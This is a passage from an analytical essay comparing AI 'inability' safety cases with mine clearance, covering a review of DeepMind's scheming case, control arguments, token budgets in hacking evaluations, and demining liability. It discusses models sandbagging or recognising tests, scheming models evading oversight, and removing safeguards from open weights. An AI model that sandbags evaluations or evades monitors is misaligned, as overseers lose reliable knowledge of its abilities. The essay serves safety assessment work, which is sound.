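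The second premise holds if the model lacks either the stealth or the awareness. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that it lacks the stealth and 70% confident that it lacks the awareness. If those judgements are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 91%. But both rest on the same kind of test, so sandbagging or poor elicitation could make both judgements wrong. In the worst case, they are always wrong together, and the chance stays at 70%. If the assessor is also 80% confident in the first premise, and treats the two premises as independent, their confidence in the whole argument is 73% in the better case and 56% in the worst.

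### What four person-months of review found

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, about four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the main claim at the start and an invitation to comment on a draft at the end. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and its evaluations, and found the case more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model.

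For each claim, they asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They sorted the answers into five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Gemini did badly on the tests | Moderate support | Moderate support |
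| Gemini lacks the ability that matters in real use | Weak support | Weak support |

The same low scores can support a claim that a model lacks a specific behaviour better than a claim that it lacks a broader ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without the tested behaviour would score this low 95% of the time, and a model with it would do so only 20% of the time. An assessor who started out 50% confident that the behaviour was missing should now be 83% confident. But a model with the broader ability might still score this low because it gives up too soon or handles its tools clumsily. If models with the broader ability would score this low 70% of the time, and models without it 95% of the time, the assessor's confidence that the ability is missing should rise only from 50% to 58%.

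The awareness tests were the narrower of the two sets. In nine of the eleven, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Most tests also took place in a single session, but a model in daily use might learn about its situation gradually from its instructions, tools and stored notes.

Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Two others were weak evidence against it. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time, though the test measured influence more than stealth. The reviewers learned little from the fifth test, because a model could fail it through poor planning.

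The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had done nothing to rule out sandbagging. This objection is especially serious for tests of situational awareness, because models that have this ability are the most likely to recognise the test and hold back. The reviewers sometimes ask for "proof" that there was no sandbagging, which no one can currently provide. It would be more reasonable to ask DeepMind to train the model on correct examples of each test and report the new scores.

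### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers' main objection to the first premise was that people have caused severe harm without any special skill at hiding their actions. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a bad change that the ordinary controls failed to stop.

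Only one of these two examples meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm. DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion. Both events were also accidents, so DeepMind could reply that its argument was about scheming.

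That reply would be stronger if the main claim were limited to scheming, but the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which also covers accidents and every other route to harm. The reviewers understood that DeepMind deliberately chose the broad wording, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike case is good evidence against that assumption. It is weaker evidence about scheming, though it shows that ordinary oversight can let a very damaging change through. The Société Générale case, which the reviewers mention only briefly, may be more relevant, because a trader there hid positions that cost the bank billions of euros.

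The evidence on situational awareness had a similar problem. The reviewers found that the cited sources support the idea that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that "basic" awareness is the minimum needed for severe harm. One source also discusses failures that require no situational awareness, and the safety case did not mention them.

The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities, not just one, because the way people use a model can supply an ability it lacks. For example, a model that can't work out its situation may find the facts in its instructions. This change would help if either ability alone were enough for harm, but it wouldn't address accidents like the CrowdStrike outage, which required neither.

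### A claim without a boundary

A more basic complaint was that DeepMind had not said what its claim covered. "AI model" could mean the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and supporting software. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. The reviewers wrote their own description of the system, which listed eleven components, including the people who set tasks and review results. DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model.

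The period the case covered was also vague. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but didn't specify a measurable sign that would show it had stopped holding. Meanwhile, DeepMind was working to improve planning, creativity and understanding of other people's beliefs, because these abilities make a model more useful. They also contribute to stealth, so DeepMind was trying to add some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on.

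The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google had used the case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than the one it was written to meet.

This safety case doesn't define the boundary of its claim clearly enough for anyone to check, after an accident at Google, whether the claim was false. If the model had caused the accident through a tool, in a department outside DeepMind, people could plausibly argue either way. By contrast, when a mine turns up near a cleared field, investigators can check the recorded boundary to find out whether the deminers missed it.

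### Why the reviewers wanted more than tests

The reviewers concluded that tests of a model's behaviour cannot on their own give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision, partly because very low failure rates are hard to show. They cite a typical required failure rate of about one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, which no known method can demonstrate by testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini described the same limit for software. A developer might reasonably accept a less strict target for an AI model used inside one company, but would have to state and defend it.

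Another reason is that a test only records what the model did, while the safety case is about what it could do. A model that leaves the configuration file alone may not have understood that it could change the file, or may have understood and done nothing. Tests of stealth also stop working once a model is stealthy enough to pass as harmless.

The reviewers would add other evidence, including studies of the model's internal workings and checks on the organisation. They want to know who controls changes to the model, whether the model could tamper with its own tests, and who has authority to stop a release. Process checks alone are not enough for an AI auditor, and the reviewers think the same is true of product tests.

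### What DeepMind had already conceded

The review lists 20 defeaters and marks half of them as ones that DeepMind had already noted. On the first premise, DeepMind had conceded that:

- a model might not need stealth if it had some other superhuman skill, such as writing code that no reviewer could understand
- a model could act faster than its overseers
- AI agents may have more opportunities to cause harm than employees do
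- companies may oversee AI less closely than people, especially if there is a great deal of AI-written code to review
- economic pressure could weaken oversight further.

On the second premise, it conceded that both sets of tests might be too hard or too specific, and that low scores might reflect sandbagging, awareness of the test or poor supporting software. It also conceded that the human comparisons were few and noisy, and said their results should be taken "with a pinch of salt".

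Several of these concessions would defeat the argument if true, but DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. DeepMind listed its doubts but gave no criteria like those that let a demining authority declare its work done and accept the residual risk.

Outsiders identified the problems in the other half of the list, which include the breadth of the main claim, the lack of consensus on situational awareness, the narrowness of the awareness tests and the possibility that the deployment itself supplies a missing ability. The six members noticed many of the problems when they first read the case separately, before the detailed analysis began. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit with little effort by asking half a dozen independent people to read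 a draft and write down their doubts, particularly if some have experience in safety engineering.

Clymer and colleagues had similarly proposed in 2024 that third parties write a "risk case" to accompany each safety case, so that regulators would hear the arguments against a system as well as those for it. The reviewers wrote three short such counter-cases, on the tests, on human oversight and on the lack of organisational checks.

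### Rebuilding the case for a robot company

In August 2026, two of the reviewers and four new colleagues tried to apply DeepMind's argument in another setting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, that makes robots for factories and laboratories where people work alongside them. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software.

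RobotCorp could not use DeepMind's case as it stood. The reviewers had assumed a harm threshold of $1 billion for DeepMind, which was far too high for RobotCorp because it could not tolerate a loss of more than $10 million. The case also relied on oversight inside Google, which customers who buy the model don't get.

This led the RobotCorp team to argue that DeepMind's inability case was really a control case. By the definitions of Clymer and colleagues, the team seems to be right about stealth. A model needs stealth only if someone is watching, so without oversight, a model that lacks stealth could still cause harm. The claim about situational awareness depends less directly on oversight, but it had only weak support.

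The new case requires the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to be below one in 10,000. Half of that allowance goes to harm involving human malice and a quarter to honest mistakes, which leaves one in 40,000 for scheming. For scheming that reaches people through the robots' software, the case has three parts: the model's inability to scheme, physical limits on the robots that software can't override, and checks on code before the company accepts it.

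The team kept DeepMind's argument as the first part but found "a strong case" for removing it. They had looked for simplifications in it that were false but close enough to the truth to be useful. None of the four candidates, which included treating AI stealth as equivalent to human stealth, qualified. Many of the doubts would defeat a case that relied on inability alone, but they matter less when the case relies mostly on physical limits and code checks. The team plans to omit the inability part from any future version.

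The rebuilt case is not evidence that control works better. RobotCorp is fictional, nobody has gathered the evidence for the new controls, and the team had no precedent for one of them, a check for harmful behaviour spread across several code changes. The company ended up deciding only whether to pay for more work, not whether to use the agent. The August paper also shares two authors with the April review, so it isn't a second independent opinion of DeepMind's case.

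If a supplier could show that its model was incapable of serious harm in any setting, every customer could rely on that. Without such an argument, each customer has to design and justify its own controls. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that customers may also have no control over a supplier's updates to its model. RobotCorp handles this by allowing an updated agent only to suggest changes until the company has tested it again.

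### When a developer cannot claim absence

A developer whose evidence is too weak to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability can switch to relying on safeguards, without concluding that the model is dangerous. Anthropic did this as a precaution for some weapons-related dangers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI later did the same with ChatGPT Agent.

Safeguards can be worth adding even when a model probably lacks the capability. Suppose they would cost $20 million, and a model with the capability would cause an average of $10 billion of harm without them. If the safeguards would prevent 90% of that harm, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model has the capability exceeds about 0.2%. To justify leaving them out, the developer would have to show that the chance is below that. Tests that leave a 2% or 5% chance are far from good enough, although either result would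 sound reassuring.

Google took an intermediate position on hacking. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a significant risk of severe harm, and sets an "alert threshold" well below each one. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping hackers. Google still claimed that the model was below the critical level, but announced that it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

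Its model card from May 2025 made inability claims about four kinds of danger, with very different evidence:

| Danger | Result for the March version | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate, detailed knowledge, but no consistent or complete help with the hardest stages | Below critical level |
| Hacking | 75 of 76 easy, 10 of 13 medium and 1 of 13 hard exercises on one set | Below critical level, but alert threshold reached for helping hackers |
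| Automating AI research | Average score of 0.73 on a set of research tasks | Below critical level |
| Scheming | 2 of 5 stealth and 2 of 11 awareness challenges | Below critical level |

The hacking scores show how an inability argument weakens as models improve. Once a model solves 75 of 76 easy exercises, its developer can no longer use the cyber template's shortcut of testing only the easiest risk models. The developer has to argue from the hard exercises, which are fewer and have a less certain relation to real attacks.

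The claim about weapons has a different weakness. "No consistent or complete help" does not rule out occasional or partial help, and a determined user can ask again. Google acknowledged that the model might lower some barriers for people with few resources. The claim therefore depends on a judgement about how much help is too much.

When Google updated the model in May, it repeated only some of the hacking tests. On one set of 48 exercises, the new version solved 22 and the March version had solved 21. Google relied on the March results for the other three dangers, reasoning that two versions released weeks apart were unlikely to differ much. That was plausible, but as the reviewers of the scheming case pointed out a year later, evidence about one version doesn't guarantee anything about the next.

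Google's rules for scheming were also vague about when the inability argument would stop applying. Its framework says that further safeguards may be needed once a model can reason effectively towards its own ends "in ways that cannot be monitored". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, gave this part of the framework 25%, partly because Google did not define what would count as ability or inability. Without that definition, two people could disagree about whether the same results still supported the company's inability case.

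By 2026 several researchers doubted that inability arguments would remain useful for the strongest models. The RobotCorp team wrote in August that such arguments would probably no longer be viable for these models. The team cited an incident that year involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which they thought the agent had shown both stealth and situational awareness.

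Control arguments may only postpone the problem. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which considers models that might manipulate the people around them, expects inability arguments to fail first and control arguments to become hard to defend once models are about as capable as human experts, because the developer has to show that its red team tried attacks at least as good as the model's own. The paper's alternative is to argue that the model is trustworthy, but the RobotCorp team knew of no safety case that a customer could use to argue this.

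Inability claims will probably remain valid longest for small models and narrowly defined harms. A customer like RobotCorp might therefore do better with an older, weaker coding agent, if the supplier can still show what the agent can't do.

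## What turned up after release

People who farm cleared land or use a released AI model unintentionally continue the search, usually for much longer than the deminers or testers did. Sometimes they find mines or capabilities that the first search missed. Deminers have patchy records of such finds going back to the 1990s. For AI models, most of the evidence comes from testers who gave a model more computing power and found that it could do more.

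### Mines on land already handed over

GICHD's review of post-clearance inspection has data on later finds for three of its six unnamed countries. In Country A, 58 missed mines and other explosives turned up on handed-over land between 1998 and 2010. Inspectors there had found eight mines since 2004. In Country B, there were 83 finds in 2010 alone, according to unofficial reports. In Country C, nobody had ever found a missed explosive on handed-over land.

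These numbers don't show that Country B's deminers did worse work than Country A's. The 83 items could have come from land released in any earlier year, and we can't convert the count into a rate without knowing the total area released or the number of explosives it once held.

The counts are also incomplete. An explosive is counted only if someone finds it, recognises it and tells an official. A farmer who expects the authority to close the field may move the explosive to the edge and not report it. Heavily used land will produce more finds than little-used land with the same number of mines. Accidents are harder to hide, but official statistics on them are scarce.

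Country A's two figures give a rough idea of how much may be missing. Inspectors checked at most 5% of the land. If they chose that land at random, their eight finds suggest at least 150 more mines in the part they didn't check. Yet people reported only 58 items, over a period nearly twice as long. Most of the missed mines may therefore have stayed in the ground or gone unreported. The estimate could also be too high, because the inspectors' search included the ground between survey lanes, which no one had cleared.

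### Jordan reopens the valley

Jordan went back to land it had already declared clear, and published much of what it found. The army's Royal Engineering Corps had started clearing mines in 1993, before national or international standards existed. Odibat reports in *Demining Quality Management* that by 2007 the corps had cleared 266 minefields in the Jordan Valley, which once held 95,500 mines. No one had monitored the army's work or sampled the land afterwards.

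Two mine accidents in 2007 and 2008 caused casualties. In many areas, the number of mines the army had recovered also didn't match the number originally laid. *The Challenge of Managing Mine Action in Jordan* (Al-Hussein, 2019) describes the dilemma this created for the civilian demining authority, which Al-Hussein chairs. The land was officially clear and farmers were already cultivating it, so reopening it meant casting doubt on fields people depended on. The authority decided to reopen it in 2009.

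Its teams searched at least 25% of each area, and up to 75% if they found an explosive. Odibat, a quality management officer at the authority, expected this to cost nearly 60% as much as the original clearance and to take 60% as long. On the northern border, the authority monitored and sampled the work from the start, which added about 10% to cost and time.

In December 2012 Jordan expected to finish the re-check within two years. According to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2018 Report* (2018), a later plan called for six manual teams and $2 million for the last 5.4 square kilometres, but there were only two teams until October 2015 and four for the next two years. The work ended in June 2018.

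No single source gives the total number of mines found. Jordan's *Declaration of completion of implementation of Article 5 of the Convention* (2012) covers the first four years. Mine Action Review gives figures for 2015 in its country report *Jordan*, for 2016 in *Clearing the Mines 2017* (2017) and for 2017 in its 2018 report. Jordan's yearly report under the mine ban treaty, *نموذج الابلاغ للبند 7* (2019), lists the last six mines.

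| Period | Area re-checked (square kilometres) | Anti-personnel mines | Anti-vehicle mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to October 2012 | 10.5 | 823 | 253 |
| 2013 and 2014 | 1.65 | No figure | No figure |
| 2015 | 0.65 | 170 | 4 |
| 2016 | 1.36 | 100 | 3 |
| 2017 | 1.44 | 75 | 2 |
| 2018 | 0.96 | 6 | 0 |

The known finds total 1,436 mines and hundreds of other explosives. Those mines are about 1.5% of the 95,500 in Odibat's account, so the army seems to have removed the great majority. But it still left about one mine per hectare, the highest density that Trevelyan thought might be acceptable in Afghanistan.

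The true figure was probably higher. A 25% sample will usually miss a lone mine, and lone mines were common. Teams found exactly one mine in five of ten areas they finished between May and October 2012. Unless the teams usually searched well beyond the minimum, they will have passed as clear some fields that still had a mine.

### Missing mines on the northern border

The gap in the records was larger on the border with Syria, where a belt of 93 minefields ran for 104 kilometres. The records listed 135,570 mines. By April 2012 the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid (NPA) had destroyed 119,554, which leaves about 16,000 unaccounted for. In February 2012 NPA had given a lower estimate of the number missing, between 9,345 and 10,083, perhaps because it had allowed for some that had exploded. Mine Action Review puts the gap at more than 10,000.

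Floods and shifting soil may have carried some mines out of the recorded areas, and others had probably exploded. NPA also suspected that soldiers or smugglers had removed some without recording it. The explanation matters to people nearby because a mine that a flood moved, unlike one that exploded, could still hurt someone and may now be in an unmarked field.

NPA began searching the land beside the old belt. It found 98 anti-personnel mines and three anti-tank mines in the first five areas it finished, which covered 0.89 square kilometres. At that density, the 7 square kilometres that Jordan wanted to check would hold about 800 mines, less than a tenth of even NPA's estimate. Jordan argued that the number of missing mines could not be used to estimate how many were still there. That seems right for the land NPA searched, though floods could have carried some mines further.

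The Jordan Valley followed the same pattern. In *Finding Legacy Minefields in the Jordan Valley*, Odibat estimates that 15% of 150,000 mines there, or 22,500, were unaccounted for. His earlier article gives a much lower total of 95,500, but even 15% of that would be ten times what the re-check is known to have found. A gap in the records is a good reason to search again, but it can greatly overstate the danger.

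After 2012, hundreds of thousands of Syrian refugees crossed the former mine belt on foot. Al-Hussein notes no reported injuries among them. This is encouraging evidence about the routes they took, since someone would probably have set off any anti-personnel mine near the surface. It is weaker evidence about the ground between those routes and about anti-vehicle mines, which usually take more weight to set off.

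### Complete, with 12 square kilometres to check

Jordan declared on 24 April 2012 that it no longer knew or suspected that any area contained anti-personnel mines, although both re-checks were still going on. The formal declaration in December reported newly discovered mined areas and listed about 12 square kilometres still to check.

Jordan argued that it had made every effort to identify mined areas and had cleared all those it identified, and that the treaty's members had always accepted some residual risk. Mine Action Review disagreed, and for years listed Jordan as violating the treaty because it had not asked for a new deadline. Mine Action Review has the better argument, because a government would be unlikely to search 12 square kilometres for missing mines if it did not suspect that there were any.

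No one would have discovered the problem from casualty figures. The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, part of its profile of Jordan, dates the last known casualties to 2011. But teams found hundreds of mines after that, and by the time of Odibat's first article, two vehicles had set off anti-personnel mines without hurting anyone.

Fighting in Syria stopped NPA's northern re-check in February 2013. In 2018 the army reported that it had checked the remaining areas itself, but as of that October the civilian authority had not been able to verify this. Mine Action Review's *Jordan* nevertheless concluded in 2019 that Jordan was complying with the treaty again. The authority had reopened the valley because nobody independent had checked the army's work there, and part of the border may now also lack an independent check.

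### The same model with twenty times the budget

A model's token budget is the amount of text it can process in one attempt, including its own reasoning. Testers cap it to save money. If the cap is too low, the test stops while the model is still making progress, and the result looks like a lack of ability.

In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much this matters for hacking. AISI's time horizon is stricter than METR's because the model has to complete tasks of that length 80% of the time rather than 50%.

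| | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Horizon at 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Trend for the strongest models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The first row is more reliable. AISI said in May 2026 that the longest task in this set was 12 hours long, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. A bigger token budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

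AISI had warned about this in March in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular sells testing, so it has an interest in telling developers to test more, but AISI saw the effect on its own tasks too.

The extra computing cost little. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The attacker in the electricity company example, who has $10,000, could afford about a thousand such attempts. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a week can take a model billions of tokens. If the most expensive attempts used all 50 million, a billion tokens would cost roughly $1,200, which this attacker could also afford. Testers who stop at 50 million tokens therefore give the model less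 computing than this attacker could buy.

Testers who stop when returns diminish may stop too early. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose each doubling adds five points. A tester who raises the budget by 10% will gain only about 0.7 points and may conclude that the model has reached its limit, though three more doublings would add 15. Testers should therefore raise the budget in large steps.

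Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar effect in GPT-5.3 Codex. It estimated that the model could complete hacking tasks of about three hours half the time with 2 million tokens, The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. When Lyptus re-ran the failed tasks with 10 million tokens, this time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study.

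Some of that increase may have come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget. If a model succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, repeating only the failures will raise its success rate to 75%, even with the same token budget for each attempt. The result is still relevant to an attacker, who can also try again, but it doesn't isolate the effect of more computing.

### Where more computing adds little

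Gains in other subjects varied widely. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual, summaries of their own earlier work so they could keep going, and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. The table compares their results at the usual budget with those at the new limit. Where the usual budget varies, the table uses its upper end.

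| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points, except HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
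| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

The two software tests already had large budgets, so there was less to gain from increasing them. The HealthBench result is more surprising, because a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The mathematics result is unreliable, because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

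In half the attempts, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was right, which a real user may not be able to do. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. An attacker usually gets such feedback by seeing whether a break-in worked, but someone asking how to make a weapon may not learn that the answer was wrong until much later. Low scores on hacking tests with small token budgets are therefore especially weak evidence that a model can't hack. All ten models that AISI tested on capture-the-flag exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

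### Has anyone refuted a developer's claim?

These re-tests changed testers' published scores. It is harder to find a public case of a re-test showing that a developer's formal inability argument for a released model was wrong. This may be because the arguments were right. It may also be because developers replace models within months, so few people re-test old ones, and because a claim that doesn't specify a budget, user or date is hard to refute.

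The closest case involving further training may be a genetic-sequence model whose developers had filtered out knowledge of viruses. When Wei and colleagues retrained the model, it quickly recovered some of that knowledge. This undermined the filtering as evidence that the model lacked a dangerous capability, but did not show that the model could help anyone make a virus.

A newer version's success does not refute a claim that an older version lacked a capability, even if both have the same name. For example, AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish. Anyone comparing an early test with a later one therefore has to check that both used the same weights.

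### False claims and expired claims

A claim that was wrong from the start calls for a different response from one that was true when made but has since become false. If deminers missed a mine, they may have missed others elsewhere in the same way. If a flood carried a mine onto land they had cleared properly, their other fields may still be safe, apart from any that also flooded.

| | Minefield | AI model |
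|---|---|---|
| False | Deminers missed a mine inside the recorded area and depth | A user succeeds within the claim's limits and before its expiry date |
| Expired | A flood later brings a mine onto cleared land | A user succeeds after the expiry date, with better tools or cheaper computing |
| True but too narrow | The mine lay outside the recorded boundary | Success takes more money than the claim allowed for |

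In May 2026, floods on the Euphrates brought mines and other explosives to the surface in the Deir Az Zor region of eastern Syria, so earlier claims that the ground was safe no longer held. Demining teams had to re-clear areas they had already cleared (Boateng, 2026, *Syria floods uncover unexploded ordnance in Deir Az Zor region*).

Jordan's case is harder to classify. If the army overlooked a mine, its claim was false. If a flood brought the mine in after clearance, the claim was true when made but no longer held. If the flood came before 1993, the mine may have been outside the recorded minefield all along. Someone who finds the mine decades later often can't tell which of these happened.

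A stored model does not change, so AI developers who keep the exact version they tested, along with its tools, prompts and settings, can repeat the original test years later. If the model succeeds using only what was available at the time, the testers missed something, but if it needs newer tools, their search may have been sound.

In AISI's measurements, for example, one model's time horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours with a larger token budget and no new training. If a developer had used the 40-minute figure to claim that an attacker with $10,000 could not get the model to do two-hour hacking tasks reliably, the claim would have been false from the start. Limiting the claim to 2.5 million tokens per attempt would have made it true but of little use, because an attacker could exceed that limit for a few dollars.

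A developer should not be able to excuse every failure by saying that conditions have changed. If it claims that a model will lack a capability until 30 September, it is promising that its safety margin will cover new tools until then. If a new tool gives the model that capability in August, the claim was false because the margin was too small. A limit set in dollars also allows more as token prices fall. An attack that needs $40,000 worth of tokens today would cost $10,000 after a fourfold fall in prices, even if the model and its tools stayed the same.

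Some published claims state a condition under which they would no longer hold. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor, and made its conclusion about further development conditional on trends continuing. A conditional conclusion is better than an open-ended assurance, but readers also need to know how far the trend can move before METR would withdraw it.

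Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to the 17 June version, had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels. In two of the tests on automating AI research, the model's best attempts beat the best solutions by human experts, although its average was below theirs. A user who tries repeatedly may get a better result than the average, so Google should also report the best attempts in later tests.

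### Reporting, recall and repair

Villagers who find a mine usually want it removed, but people who discover that a model can break into power stations may want to keep using it. A developer can look for signs of such use in its records if the model runs on its own servers, but it has no such records when people run the model on their own machines.

Outside testers can't always report their findings freely. Because METR had received sensitive information for its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published report. This kind of review can protect secrets, but it also gives the developer some control over what the public learns if its own claim was wrong.

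Demining has clearer duties once someone reports a find. Jordan made the treaty members' standard promise to report, fence off and destroy any mines found later. In December 2025, more than 13 years after Jordan declared its demining complete, its army extended an agreement with the Arab Potash Company on finding and clearing mines, according to Petra's *Army, Arab Potash sign addendum on mine clearance cooperation* (2025). A developer could make similar promises in its safety case, stating who will receive reports, how quickly it will restrict the model and when it will publish the finding.

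A developer can withdraw a model on its own servers from every user at once, while Jordan needed nine years to work through the minefields in the valley. Withdrawal disrupts customers who have built products on the model, so the developer should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to withdraw the model.

When a testing method proves faulty, the developer should recheck everything that relied on it, as Jordan did by reviewing the whole valley after a failed inspection. For example, a developer that has relied on hacking tests capped at 2.5 million tokens should repeat them with larger budgets for every model still in use, including those with no reported problems.

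None of this can recall a model that people have downloaded. Before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues judged that it would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models. They acknowledged that some scores were uncertain by several percentage points. If someone shows that their judgment was wrong, OpenAI can publish a warning and a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. They can also remove its safeguards, which may matter more for larger models. In the two model families that *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) examined, removing safeguards had a greater effect on dangerous capabilities in larger models.

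Downloadable weights do make errors easier to discover, because independent researchers can re-test the exact version for years, with as much testing and further training as their resources allow. A developer can then warn those most at risk, such as electricity companies, and help them fix the weaknesses that the model can exploit. This reduces the danger to those companies but doesn't remove it.

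## Who is blamed when the claim proves false

If a farmer loses a foot on land that deminers have released, someone has to decide whether the deminers were at fault and who should compensate the farmer. International demining standards cover fault in some detail but leave much of compensation to national law. For AI models, neither question is settled.

### A missed mine is not enough

Under the international standard, a demining organisation is not automatically liable for a missed mine. UNMAS links liability to breaches of an agreed policy or procedure, so investigators have to find out whether the organisation followed the national rules for releasing land. If it did, it made all reasonable effort and in principle is not liable.

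There are four exceptions. In principle, the organisation is liable for an accident if the investigation shows that:

- it caused the accident through wilful or criminal misconduct, gross negligence, recklessness or flagrant indifference to people's safety
- it lacked the accreditation or licence for the work that led to the release
- it wilfully broke national policy or standards
- it made gross procedural errors or departed grossly from the agreed method.

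These exceptions don't cover every case. A tired deminer who skips part of one lane has not followed the procedure, so the organisation can't claim full compliance. But the mistake wasn't wilful, and it may not have been grossly negligent. National law has to settle cases like this.

According to UNMAS's 2021 note on all reasonable effort, a demining organisation takes temporary responsibility for an area when it receives the task, and the government regains full responsibility at handover. By accepting the land, the government accepts that the remaining risk is tolerably low. The official who signs the completion certificate acts for the state and takes on no personal liability. UNMAS holds the state responsible for victims everywhere, including on land that nobody knew was mined.

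GICHD's *A Guide to Liability and Insurance in Mine Action* (2011) explains that French contract law distinguishes between promising to take care and promising a result. Someone who promised only to take care is liable if the claimant proves negligence, while someone who promised a result is liable if it does not come about. Deminers who promise all reasonable effort are promising only to take care, but a family that receives a certificate may well think it has been promised a result.

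A contract can change these rules. Commercial clients sometimes insist that the demining company keep part of the remaining risk, and the company must decide whether to take the job on those terms. Kyiv Post's *What is liability?*, an opinion article about Ukraine, mentions contracts that oblige the company to return if someone later finds an explosive.

### Investigating a find

After an accident, an authority has to consider more than blame. GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks* includes a flowchart for these cases. The authority arranges support for the victims and compares the accident report with its database. If the accident happened on released land, investigators look for a "nonconformity", a point where the work did not meet the requirements. The authority also considers whether the accident has revealed a new contaminated area, whether anything else has been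 found nearby, and whether the land is still safe to use.

UNMAS wants investigators to find the root cause and, if necessary, change the national policy. In the Type 72 case, for example, the teams would not be liable, because they had followed their procedures. The mistake was relying on detectors that could not reliably detect that mine, and punishing the teams would not have corrected it.

But if the authority approved the equipment, it will be investigating its own decision. GICHD's checklist covers how countries deal with such conflicts of interest, whether the authority may withhold or redact its report, and whether a victim's family may read it. The operator and the authority hold nearly all the records, so a family that can't read the report will struggle to prove gross negligence or anything else.

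### One mine in four countries

GICHD also compares the national standards of Jordan, Lao PDR, Lebanon and Mozambique. Suppose a team follows every procedure but misses a mine within the required depth, and someone steps on it after handover.

| Country and date of standard | General rule | Likely result for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | Liability passes to the government when the authority formally accepts the land | Not liable |
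| Lao PDR, 2007 | An operator is liable only if a formal investigation finds that it did not meet the clearance requirements | May have to clear the land again |
| Lebanon, 2020 | An operator is liable only if an independent investigation finds misconduct or a failure to follow the process | Not liable if its records show all reasonable effort |
| Mozambique, 2002 | The national authority takes on no liability for remaining mines | May face a claim under national law or its contract |

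The similar rules in Laos and Lebanon could produce different results. Lebanon's rule is about the team's effort, while the Laotian standard, which the 2011 guide reproduces, is about whether the team achieved the "clearance requirements". If those include removing every specified hazard to a given depth, a careful team that missed one did not achieve them. The penalty is mild, however. The regulator can order the operator to clear the land again and can suspend its accreditation until it corrects the problem. It cannot order compensation, which the victim has to seek under the ordinary law or a contract.

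Jordan's rule is the simplest. After handover the operator has little to lose except its reputation, so the check at handover is very important. The authority requires internal and external quality reports before it accepts land. Much of the Jordan Valley had no external check, and the state later had to search it again.

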